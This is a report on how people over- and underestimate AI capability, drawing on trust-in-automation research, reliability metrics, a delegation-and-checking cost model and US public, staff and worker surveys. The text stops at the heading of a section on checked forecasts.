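# Over- and underestimation of AI capability, and which disclosures correct it

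## What it means to misjudge an AI system

People overestimate an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they believe it does a task better than it does, and underestimate it when they believe it does the task worse. An accountant who overestimates a system and never checks its figures will eventually file a wrong one, and a colleague who underestimates it and refuses to use it may spend an afternoon on work it could have finished in a minute. Most current debate is about large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it, and about the chatbots and agents that companies build on them. An agent carries out a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a database.

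The beliefs of three groups matter most. Users decide whether to use an AI system and whether to check its output. Deployers, the organisations that use the system in their own work or offer it to others, decide which tasks to give it and who, if anyone, reviews its output. Policymakers write rules for systems they may never have used.

These people's beliefs rest partly on disclosure, which is information about a system's performance or limits that reaches those who use, buy or regulate it. Disclosure can be a model card or system card, in which the developer describes a model or product, its tests and its limits. It can also be an evaluation report, in which the developer or an outsider describes how someone tested a system and what it scored, or uncertainty communication, a statement in numbers or words of how likely a particular answer is to be right. Whether any of these makes beliefs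 more accurate depends on what people are getting wrong.

In this report, capability means what an AI system can do on a stated task under stated conditions. Nobody can say whether a system "can do law" without specifying the legal task, the tools available and the standard for success. Calibration is how closely people's beliefs about a system's performance match its actual performance. Overreliance and underreliance describe behaviour. People overrely when they use a system's output where they should not, and underrely when they refuse it where it would help.

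### Belief is one thing, behaviour another

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See compared people's trust in a machine with what the machine could do. They call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which tends to lead to disuse. Misuse here means relying on automation for more than it can do, rather than malicious use, the word's usual sense in AI policy. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

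Lee and See also distinguished belief, attitude, intention and behaviour. In their account, trust is an attitude that grows out of beliefs, and reliance is a behaviour. An operator may trust the automation but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Inferring beliefs from behaviour is therefore risky. A nurse who ignores a good diagnostic tool may underestimate it or may simply be busy, and disclosing the tool's accuracy helps only if the nurse underestimates it.

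### Four things a belief can be about

"How good is it?" runs together at least four questions, and people can be right about one while being badly wrong about another.

A claim about an AI system's capability can concern the best it can do under good elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort testers use to draw out that performance. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the word in inverted commas because they do not assume that models are agents. On this view, a failure after a careless prompt is weak evidence of inability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. A single failure may also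 result from ambiguous wording or from the software that reads the answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) counts only a stable pattern across groups of similar test items as capability.

Daily reliability is a separate matter, partly because people use products built around a model rather than the bare model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that one base model can support very different products, depending on the instructions, filters, tools and memory around it. A product also has to work repeatedly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems). One of their measures, consistency, takes the share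 r of runs in which a model solves a given task, computes (2r − 1)², and averages over tasks. A system that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 75% on the benchmark and has a consistency of 1. A system that solves every task three times out of four also scores 75%, but its consistency is 0.25, and a user can't learn which jobs to hand over to it.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on customer-service tasks and barely any on general assistant tasks. They used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up each, so the size of the lag could differ elsewhere. There is little other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic evaluations of agent reliability as limited and unstandardised, and adds that some faults, such as reliance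 on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

Measured benefit is the difference between what people achieve with a system and what people achieve without it, and it may not match what the system can do alone. Harding and Sharadin note that even if a model cannot create malware, inexperienced programmers might still be able to create malware with it. Conversely, a strong system adds little for someone who already does the task well or who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones.

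Finally, people hold beliefs about what later systems will do. These matter most to policymakers and to anyone signing a contract for several years.

Suppose a hospital manager reads that a model has beaten specialists on a diagnostic benchmark. The manager may be right about the model's best performance, too optimistic about how well the product will handle the hospital's untidy records and how much it will help doctors who are already good, and too pessimistic about next year's version. Saying that the manager "overestimates AI" would describe only two of these four judgments.

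### How an average hides errors

Even with the question fixed, a user can be right about a system's average performance and wrong about its performance on every task. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on task A and 55% of the time on task B, and a user who encounters both equally often believes it is right 75% of the time on each. The user's average belief matches the system's average performance, but the user underestimates the system by 20 points on A and overestimates it by 20 points on B.

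The user who estimates 75% for everything is calibrated on average, but their trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and functional specificity is how far that trust attaches to particular functions instead of the whole machine.

The same problem arises with the confidence that systems report in their answers. Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration (whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time) separately from discrimination (whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones). A system that attached "75%" to every answer across tasks A and B would have perfect calibration and no discrimination. In their tests, calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on the general assistant tasks had not, and in some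 of the newest models it had got worse.

Averaging over people also hides their errors. If a system is right 75% of the time, and half of a survey's respondents say 95% while the other half say 55%, the mean answer is correct even though every respondent is off by 20 percentage points.

### What each error costs

How much a wrong belief matters depends on what it leads someone to do. Suppose a task costs £20 to do by hand, checking the system's answer costs £5, and an unnoticed error costs £100. The system is right 90% of the time, and work done by hand is always right. The check catches every error, and a caught error means redoing the task by hand.

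Using the system with a check then costs 5 per task, plus a one-in-ten chance of another 20, for an expected cost of 7. Using it unchecked carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, for an expected cost of 10. If an unnoticed error costs 500 instead, the expected cost of unchecked use rises to 50, while that of checked use stays at 7.

| Way of working | Unnoticed error costs 100 | Unnoticed error costs 500 |
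|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 | 20 |
| System, with a check | 7 | 7 |
| System, no check | 10 | 50 |

A user who believes the system is right 97% of the time expects a task to cost 3 without a check and 5.6 with one. This user skips the check, so each task actually costs 10 instead of the 7 it would cost with a check, a loss of 3. A user who believes the system is right 20% of the time expects a task to cost 21 with a check, so does it by hand for 20 and loses 13. In this example, underestimating the system costs more than four times as much as overestimating it.

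If an unnoticed error costs 500 instead, overestimation becomes the worse misjudgement. A user who believes the system is 99.5% accurate still skips the check and now loses 43 per task, while the pessimist still loses 13. The two misjudgements cost the same when an unnoticed error costs 200, because unchecked use then costs as much as working by hand. Neither misjudgement is therefore always worse. Underestimation probably does more harm where errors are cheap and labour is expensive, but overestimation does more harm where a single error can seriously injure a patient or ruin a company.

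The size of an error in belief is a poor guide to how much the user loses. With the stakes at 100, anyone who believes a figure between 25% and 93.75% will correctly choose to check. A user who believes 30% therefore loses nothing despite being wrong by 60 points, while one who believes 94% is wrong by only 4 points but skips the check and loses 3. High stakes also partly protect mildly optimistic users, since with 500 at risk skipping the check looks worthwhile only to someone who believes the system is right at least about 99% of the time. With the stakes at 100, the user who put both task A and task B at 75% will check everything, losing 1 on each task A and nothing on task B.

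A label that corrects a much larger error can therefore save less. Lowering one user's estimate from 97% to 93% saves 3 on every task, while raising another user's estimate from 60% to 88% saves nothing, because that user was already checking.

Whether a check is available matters just as much. Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The change from assistant to autonomous system corresponds to the step from 7 to 50 in the table.

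### Delegation and verification

The arithmetic above is a simple case of a model that Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, worked out in general form. Their worker chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking what comes back. If the worker alone succeeds with probability w and the AI with probability a, and if effort s catches a share φ(s) of the AI's errors, the chance that the task ends well is

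(1 − d)·w + d·a + d·(1 − a)·φ(s)·w

The terms stand for success by hand, success by the AI, and success after the worker catches an AI error and redoes the task. The worker weighs success against the effort of working, checking and redoing. Setting w to 1, a to 0.9 and φ to 1 for anyone who checks reproduces the table's values of 7, 10 and 20.

Huang and colleagues prove that the worker's best choice is always one of three modes: manual work, delegation with checking, or delegation without it. Because the worker's payoff is linear in d, the amount of delegation, a small change in skill, cost or belief can switch the worker abruptly from doing the job to delegating it. When they added a cost that rises with the amount of delegation, a zone of partial delegation appeared between the modes, but the broad pattern held.

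Their model also allows for checks that miss some errors. In the worked example, with the stakes at 100, a check that costs 5 is worth making only if it catches more than 62.5% of errors. Someone whose checks catch fewer than that has good reason not to check, even if their view of the system is accurate.

Huang and colleagues model misjudgment by letting the worker act on a mistaken value of a, the AI's success rate. In their main illustration the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker succeeds 75% of the time, and success is worth 14 more to the worker than failure. A worker too poor at checking the AI's output to try will delegate whenever doing the task by hand costs more than 14 × (0.75 − 0.65) = 1.4, on a scale that runs up to 5. That threshold falls to 0.7 if the worker believes the AI succeeds 70% of the time and rises to 2.1 if they believe it succeeds 60% of the time. Overestimation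 enlarges the range of workers whose output becomes worse for their employer. Underestimation keeps more people on manual work and shrinks both the gains and the losses.

Workers can over-rely on an AI system even when their beliefs about it are correct, because an employer usually loses more from a failure than the worker does. Suppose that in the worked example the worker bears only 40 of the 100 lost in a failure. The worker's expected loss from skipping the check is then 4, while checking costs 7, so a worker who knows that the system fails one time in ten will still skip the check. A better AI can even leave the employer worse off, if it leads workers who are poor at checking to stop doing the work by hand.

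Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. Alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases, and the AI did so in 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician matched them in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. This is consistent with a worker trading accuracy for speed, but the drop in accuracy amounts to two cases, and Huang and colleagues present the result as a demonstration of how to fit the model, not as a test of it.

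### Underclaiming, and beliefs that go stale

People have long warned about AI hype. The argument that underclaiming deserves equal attention owes much to *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021), a paper for researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. Bowman defines underclaiming as making any scholarly claim that implies the best systems are significantly less capable than they are. The term applies to statements rather than beliefs, which distinguishes it from underestimation, though one presumably contributes to the other.

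Bowman found several ways in which researchers underestimate AI systems. Some cite the failures of old models as if they were facts about current ones. A 2017 paper showed that simply adding distracting sentences to a reading test led the systems of the day to answer wrongly, and researchers went on citing it against "current" systems after newer models had roughly halved the error rate. Others repeated the philosophical argument that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning as though it predicted poor performance on tasks. Others quoted scores from test sets made up of questions that some model had already got wrong. Such a set can be built to give almost any model a score of zero, so the raw score is very weak evidence of ability.

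Bowman argues that underclaiming, even out of caution, can damage researchers' credibility. Researchers worried about a harmful system may be tempted to stress that it does not work. But its operator can see that it works, at least for the operator's own purposes, and will then have little reason to believe the same researchers when they correctly say that it is biased. The second argument is that a field that plays down present progress will find it hard to persuade anyone to plan for more. Bowman does not excuse hype, and thinks it is likely worst in company publicity and the press. The evidence is a set of well-chosen cases and small samples of papers, which shows that underclaiming occurs but not how common it is or how far it changes what readers believe.

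Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, accepts underclaiming as a useful check on exaggeration but sees much the same limits to it, especially that it looks only at current systems. Sharoff's example is Microsoft's 2018 announcement that its machine translation had reached human parity. Critics showed that the experiment behind the claim was flawed, but Sharoff observes that by 2025 the claim looked much more reasonable. Lin finds a related confusion in slogans such as "just autocomplete", which describe how a model is trained but are taken as judgments of what the finished product can do.

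Outdated evidence makes these misjudgments worse. Bowman drew ten papers at random from those analysing language models at a major 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, a model from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of similar design scored 96%. Readers of that literature would have compared the successes of new systems with the weaknesses of old ones. Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state which kind of model failed, whether it is well behind the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Bowman deliberately limited this rule to failures, because developers tend to carry successes over from one generation of models to the next but have no wish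 to preserve failures.

The 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested came from just three developers, which released them all between early 2024 and mid-2026. With new models arriving at that rate, someone who tested a model fairly in spring could underestimate AI capability by winter without having made a mistake. If Rabanser and colleagues are right that consistency has improved much more slowly than accuracy, someone who last tried an agent a year ago is probably out of date about what agents can do at their best, but may still be roughly right about how consistent they are.

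## Surveys of the public, managers and officials

Pollsters often ask whether AI excites or worries people, whether governments should regulate it, and whether it will do the country good. They less often ask what people think an AI system can do, and only that kind of question is directly relevant to over- and underestimation. Three American surveys from late 2025 and 2026 asked it, each in a different way.

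### What Americans say AI can do

The largest survey is the Anthropic Public Record, a series run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For the first wave, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 members of its online panel aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents rated how well "an AI tool or application could perform this task today" for 14 workplace tasks. The share who rated AI as good as humans or better ranged from 44% for service and support to 75% for research.

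Respondents answered on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted the top three points as "as good or better". The 75% therefore probably includes both people who think AI roughly matches a human researcher and people who think it far surpasses one. People who answered "don't know" or skipped the question stayed in the denominator, so the remaining 56% on service and support includes both people who rate AI below humans and people who have no opinion. That figure doesn't show that most Americans think AI is worse than humans at customer service.

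These answers can't be marked right or wrong because the question doesn't specify the task, the AI tool or the person it is compared with. "Research" might mean finding a museum's opening hours or designing a clinical trial. The tool might be a free chatbot or a team of agents, and the human might be a new colleague or a specialist. If AI was at least as good as people at whatever respondents had in mind, three quarters of them were right and some of the rest underestimated it, but if it was worse, three quarters overestimated it. The 75% figure is equally consistent with both possibilities, and the national margin of sampling error, 0.6 percentage points, hardly matters compared with that ambiguity.

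The ranking of tasks is probably more informative than the percentages themselves, since vague wording in the question affects every task. The figures were 75% for one task and 44% for another, so at least 31% of respondents must have rated AI differently on the two. Many people therefore do not apply a single opinion of AI to every task. Only test results could show whether respondents ranked the tasks correctly.

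A survey from a few weeks earlier found a much lower opinion of AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults between 7 and 16 October 2025 about generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images or other content. About 26% agreed at least somewhat that these systems can distinguish true from false, 22% that they can make the right decisions without human supervision, and 49% that they can produce reliable content.

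In Anthropic's survey, three quarters of Americans thought AI matches humans at research, while in Eom and colleagues' survey only a quarter thought it can distinguish true from false. The wording is probably the main reason for the difference. Anthropic asked for a comparison with humans, who also get things wrong. Eom and colleagues asked for an absolute judgement and offered a neutral midpoint, which about a quarter of respondents chose on each of these statements. Some respondents may also have read "distinguish" as asking whether a machine understands anything. A writer could therefore quote Anthropic's survey to argue that the public overrates AI, or Eom and colleagues' to argue that it underrates AI.

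In *The AI expectations gap*, a study published by Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic's own staff mostly the same questions. Park (2026), in a detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees were surveyed in August 2026. Respondents considered eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and said when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled expert. They were asked to judge what was technically possible, whether or not any company would use it. According to Park, the two groups gave similar answers about what AI can already do.

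This agreement is surprising because one group builds and uses these systems every day. The public may be well informed about current AI, but both groups could also be wrong. Tasks that AI clearly can or clearly cannot do also leave little room for disagreement. Few people in 2026 would doubt, for example, that AI can write an email. Between 12% and 21% of the adults, depending on the question, answered "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers, so the agreement is only between Anthropic's staff and the members of the public who felt able to answer.

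### What people know about errors

Some statements about AI have a correct answer. Eom and colleagues included several about hallucination, the tendency of AI systems to make things up. The table groups responses to five of them.

| Statement, paraphrased | Correct response | Gave it | Gave the opposite | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definitive answer from AI might still be wrong | Agree | 74% | 5% | 20% |
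| AI may give a wrong answer when asked for a fact | Agree | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| AI connected to the internet never makes things up | Disagree | 68% | 9% | 24% |
| AI always tells the truth if the prompt is well written | Disagree | 51% | 18% | 31% |
| AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way | Disagree | 49% | 15% | 36% |

Few people hold the outright misconceptions, but many do not reject them. About half of respondents either believed that a well-written prompt guarantees a true answer or took no position. That belief could cause harm because people who hold it can blame every error they catch on a bad prompt, and they have no reason to check the answers to prompts they think were good. The belief that AI invents things only when it is misused could cause harm in much the same way.

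Some of the variation may come from survey respondents' tendency to agree with statements more readily than they disagree, which would raise the number of correct answers in the first two rows and lower it in the others. That tendency can't explain all the variation, since 68% correctly disagreed with the statement about internet access.

While 53% of respondents said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating. Many people may therefore not understand a warning that uses the word without explaining it.

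The bigger gap in this evidence is that all five statements are about whether AI errs, not how often, so a person can get full marks and still badly overestimate it. Someone who thinks a chatbot is wrong half the time and someone who thinks it is wrong once in a thousand answers would both get full marks. So would two users who put its accuracy at 93% and 97%, although in the worked example where an error costs £100, the first would check the output and the second would not.

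Eom and colleagues asked less about how people think chatbots produce their answers. They found that 41.5% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". That statement is too vague to score as right or wrong, because a chatbot responds to instructions but nobody dictates its sentences.

People picture different things when they hear "AI". For *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and asked what technology first came to mind. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including films such as "The Terminator". Eom and colleagues tried to address this problem by defining AI for respondents first, but their examples ranged from self-driving cars to music recommendations, so respondents might still have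 had different technologies in mind when they answered.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes a survey by the polling company Ipsos of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. More than half said they had a good understanding of what AI is. Because they were rating their own understanding, their answers don't show how many would have passed the five items in the table.

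### Disliking AI and thinking it weak

The Public Record is good evidence that disliking AI and doubting that it works are separate attitudes, though commentators often treat them as one. Anthropic asked the same people how capable they thought AI was at various tasks and how much AI involvement they wanted in their own jobs. Even for the tasks at which they rated AI most capable, such as research and data analysis, nearly half wanted none. If "nearly half" means at least 45%, then at least a fifth of all respondents rated AI the equal of humans at research but wanted no AI involvement in their own work.

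However, Anthropic found that the better people thought AI was at a kind of task, the more willing they were to have it involved. So perceived capability may help explain which tasks people would hand over, while something else, perhaps fear for their job or pleasure in the work, keeps overall acceptance low.

The same separation shows up in medicine. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for Pew in June 2026. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable, but people were split on whether AI in health and medicine would improve or worsen patient outcomes. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding health insurance claims. They probably rank claims last because they object to a machine having the power to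 refuse someone's cover, not because they think an insurance claim is harder than a diagnosis.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health information finds it helpful. This satisfaction doesn't prove that chatbots are capable, because people who found the information useless have presumably stopped asking, and patients usually can't quickly check whether a helpful answer was also correct.

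The balance of concern and excitement about AI among US adults barely changed between August 2024 and June 2026, although developers released several generations of models and the share of Americans using chatbots rose substantially. In August 2024, 51% told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 11% were more excited than concerned. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) recorded 52% and 9%. This suggests that concern about AI does not track what people think it can do.

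People who use AI more are not always more optimistic about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, against 28% of older adults, yet those under 30 were more likely than their elders to expect AI to harm society and themselves. Across the population as a whole, however, heavy users are more optimistic than non-users. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026 and grouped them by how often they had used AI in the past month. Among heavy users, 29% expected AI to be good for the United States over ten years and 29% expected it to be bad. Among non-users, 9% expected good and 54% bad. The two groups were about equally pessimistic about personal privacy, with 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expecting a negative effect.

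Anthropic met the same difficulty in explaining why 54% of people who use AI at work every day worry about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never use it. It suggests that experience may teach people to work alongside AI or may show them its limits. If daily users are calmer because they have learned to work alongside AI, they may think it is more capable than other people do, but if they are calmer because they have seen its limits, they think it is less capable. The worry figures don't show which explanation is right, and Anthropic says it is likely some combination.

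Attitude questions have another weakness as a measure of belief, which is that people's answers can change within months. Annenberg had interviewed 1,241 of its respondents a few months earlier, and the correlation between each person's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64. The first answer therefore accounts for about 41% of the variation in the second. The share expecting a negative effect moved only from 42% to 39%, so individual answers were much less stable than the overall share. There is no reason to think that answers about capability would be more stable.

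### What the public and the experts disagree about

The best-known comparison between the public and AI experts also mostly measures attitudes. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. For its impact on how people do their jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%.

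These results do not clearly show that the public underestimates AI. More of the public than of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs (64% against 39%). People who expect AI to replace workers presumably expect it to be able to do the work, so on this question the public seems to rate AI's abilities more highly than experts do. The answers about particular occupations were mixed. Experts were far more likely to expect job losses for truck drivers (62% against 33%), while the public was more likely to expect them for musicians, teachers and doctors. Job forecasts also depend on wages, laws and what customers will accept, so they measure beliefs about capability only indirectly.

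The gap between experts and the public almost disappeared when McClain and colleagues asked about AI's faults. Seventy per cent of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Since 56% of the experts expected AI to be good for the country, at least a quarter of them must have held both views. The two views are consistent, but a single scale from "optimist" to "pessimist" cannot represent someone who holds both.

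The experts' answers are also a poor standard for judging the public's. McClain and colleagues recruited experts from among the authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences and did not weight the responses. Among the experts who responded, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, so the overall "expert view" depends a good deal on which experts responded.

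### Expectations for 2030

Sacher and colleagues found that US adults and Anthropic's staff have similar views of AI today but very different views of its future and of how much time it saves. The table combines the study's figures with one from Park's summary, the average share of a person's working time that AI could cover.

| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
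| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | more than half |
| Average share of own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |

The two surveys differed in ways that affect these numbers. Park says that Morning Consult polled the public through an opt-in online panel and weighted the results to match the adult population. Anthropic polled its own staff and did not weight their answers. Half of the public sample answered about 2027 instead of 2030. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

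The treatment of "don't know" answers matters most for the headline figure. If between 12% and 21% of adults gave that answer to the question about a Nobel-level discovery, then the 39% who said yes are only about 31% to 34% of everyone asked. The Public Record kept such people in its percentages, so figures from the two surveys are not directly comparable. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, 44% said yes, a larger rise than chance alone would normally produce in samples of this size. Either opinion was changing quickly or panels of volunteers differ from month to month in ways that weighting does not remove.

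None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 52 points. Sacher and colleagues did not find an explanation in how the two groups think about the economy. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Park reports that Sacher and colleagues think the groups have had different experiences of what AI can do, rather than holding different theories of the labour market.

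The last row of the table fits that reading, since it is about the present and the groups disagree sharply on it. This qualifies the finding that they see present capability alike. They roughly agree on which tasks AI can do, but staff report a much greater benefit from using it. Sacher and colleagues also used an economic model to convert each person's answers into a growth rate for the US economy in 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, and according to Park, beliefs about time saved contributed most to that difference. Those beliefs are people's own estimates, and only a trial that times people with and without AI can show whether they are right.

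Staff may accurately report how much AI helps in their own workplace, but their reports may be a poor guide to other workplaces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe a company that has organised its work around AI. When its staff were surveyed in August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. An Anthropic employee who says that a task takes a quarter of the time is describing work with that much use of agents, colleagues who know how to use them, and processes built to suit them. An office worker using a chatbot in a browser might accurately report saving very little time on the same task.

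Staff may also be unreliable forecasters. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to take a job at a company that builds it, and staff have an interest in their company's success. Anthropic's *Announcements* record that the company began its roadshow, the presentations to investors before its first public sale of shares, on 10 November 2026, less than four weeks after it published the survey. However, staff may have seen work that outsiders have not. Park notes that the study states in several places that employees' answers are not the company's plans or its official forecast.

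Nobody can score either group on the Nobel question until 2030, and even then people may disagree about whether a discovery was Nobel-level and how much of it was the AI's. A question about the future can show how much two groups disagree, but not which one is wrong. Stanford HAI reports a gap in the same direction in LEAP, a forecasting panel, where the public mostly expected slower progress than experts did.

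### What workers and managers report

Organisations that deploy AI depend on the judgements of the workers who use it and the managers who decide where to use it. There is more evidence about workers, although most of it is self-reported.

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched a survey of its users to accompany the Anthropic Economic Index, its series of reports on how people use Claude. The news site The Decoder reported the results in *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. Of roughly 9,700 users, about 33% said AI could do 30% to 60% of their tasks, another 14% said 60% to 90%, and around 4% thought Claude could do their entire job. These groups add up to 51%, which is the proportion who said 30% or more. The proportion who said half or more is between 18% and 51%, depending on how the 30% to 60% group divides. The breakdown therefore does not support the article's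 claim that about half of users said AI could already handle half or more of their work.

The article overstates what users believe Claude can do. A reader who believes the headline, and reasonably thinks that regular users should know, could overestimate Claude even though the survey's respondents did not.

One problem with the breakdown is that its respondents chose to use Claude, probably because it suits their work. They know their jobs better than any outside tester, which makes their estimates more credible, but few will have tried giving Claude every part of the job. A worker who says "60%" is combining tasks Claude has done for them many times with tasks they only imagine it could do.

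The wider population reports more modest benefits. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for tasks at work. Three in ten of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only about half of adults used chatbots, so roughly six in ten users reported a benefit. The question did not measure the size of the benefit.

Use of AI at work and trust in it vary widely between countries. Stanford HAI's report includes a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which 58% of employees said they used AI at work regularly or semi-regularly and 53% trusted it for work. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% used it and trust was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half used it regularly and 40%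 to 48% trusted it.

The survey does not show that Indian workers overestimate AI or that German workers underestimate it, because trust is not an estimate of performance and workers in different countries use different tools for different jobs. The samples also differ. Stanford HAI points out that the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated, and that in broader population data, AI use rises with national income, the opposite of the pattern among these employees.

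In most countries, employees in the KPMG survey also reported less organisational support for responsible governance of AI, such as clear policies and monitoring, than for AI strategy or for teaching people to use it. If they are right, many organisations that deploy AI may be encouraging its use faster than they are building the means to check it.

Managers' own beliefs are much harder to establish from these surveys. Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*, an analyst firm's commentary on the Public Record, cites the firm's own survey of 820 decision-makers in early 2026, in which 43% struggled to measure the business value of AI. It gives little detail on who these people were or how the firm recruited them, so the percentage deserves only light weight. The problem is still serious, because a manager who cannot measure what a system contributes has no means of correcting an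 overestimate or an underestimate of it. Unwarranted enthusiasm or refusal can then last for years in such a company.

To find out which of these is more common, a surveyor would need to ask executives what gain they expect from a system, later ask what gain they got, and compare both answers with an independent measure of the gain. The independent measure is needed because an executive who championed a purchase has a reason to remember it as a success. The Futurum question includes none of these steps, and a manager who struggles to measure value could be overestimating or underestimating it.

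Wilmers and colleagues used records as well as opinions, but only from one company, Anthropic. As AI agents spread through the company, it produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new tools. These records are better evidence than a manager's impression, but there was no comparison group, and employees may adopt new tools when they have more work to do. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more value. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so much of it probably goes unread.

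A smaller share of Anthropic's openings are now junior technical positions, and its hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. They may believe that agents can now do much of what junior engineers did, but the mix of jobs at a fast-growing company can shift for many other reasons. Neither Wilmers and colleagues nor the KPMG survey compared managers' estimates of AI's capability with those of the people they manage, so it remains unclear whether managers are more impressed by AI than the staff who work with it.

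### Officials

The evidence on policymakers is thinner still, because none of these surveys sampled legislators, civil servants or local officials as a group. The surveys contain a good deal about officials, but all of it is the public's opinion of them.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Over the same period, that share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, which suggests that many people were judging the party in power rather than how well its officials understand AI. In international figures that Stanford HAI collected, 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% of Singaporeans. Singapore's officials may well know more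 about AI than American officials, but these trust figures don't measure that.

The policies officials support also don't show how capable they believe AI is. A legislator might vote for compulsory testing because AI systems seem dangerously powerful, or because they seem too unreliable for public use. Similarly, The Public Record found that Americans with very different experience of AI held almost the same views on government involvement in AI. Anthropic looked separately at the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both for work and in their personal lives. They were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list and trusted AI companies more, yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in the development and regulation of AI, compared with 71% of the general public.

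## Forecasts checked against what happened

Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts about AI that can be checked because they name an outcome and a deadline. Most survey answers about AI can't be checked this way, because the questions don't specify the task or the standard for success. Enough of the forecasts' deadlines have passed to show who was wrong and whether they expected too much or too little of AI.

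### How a forecast is scored

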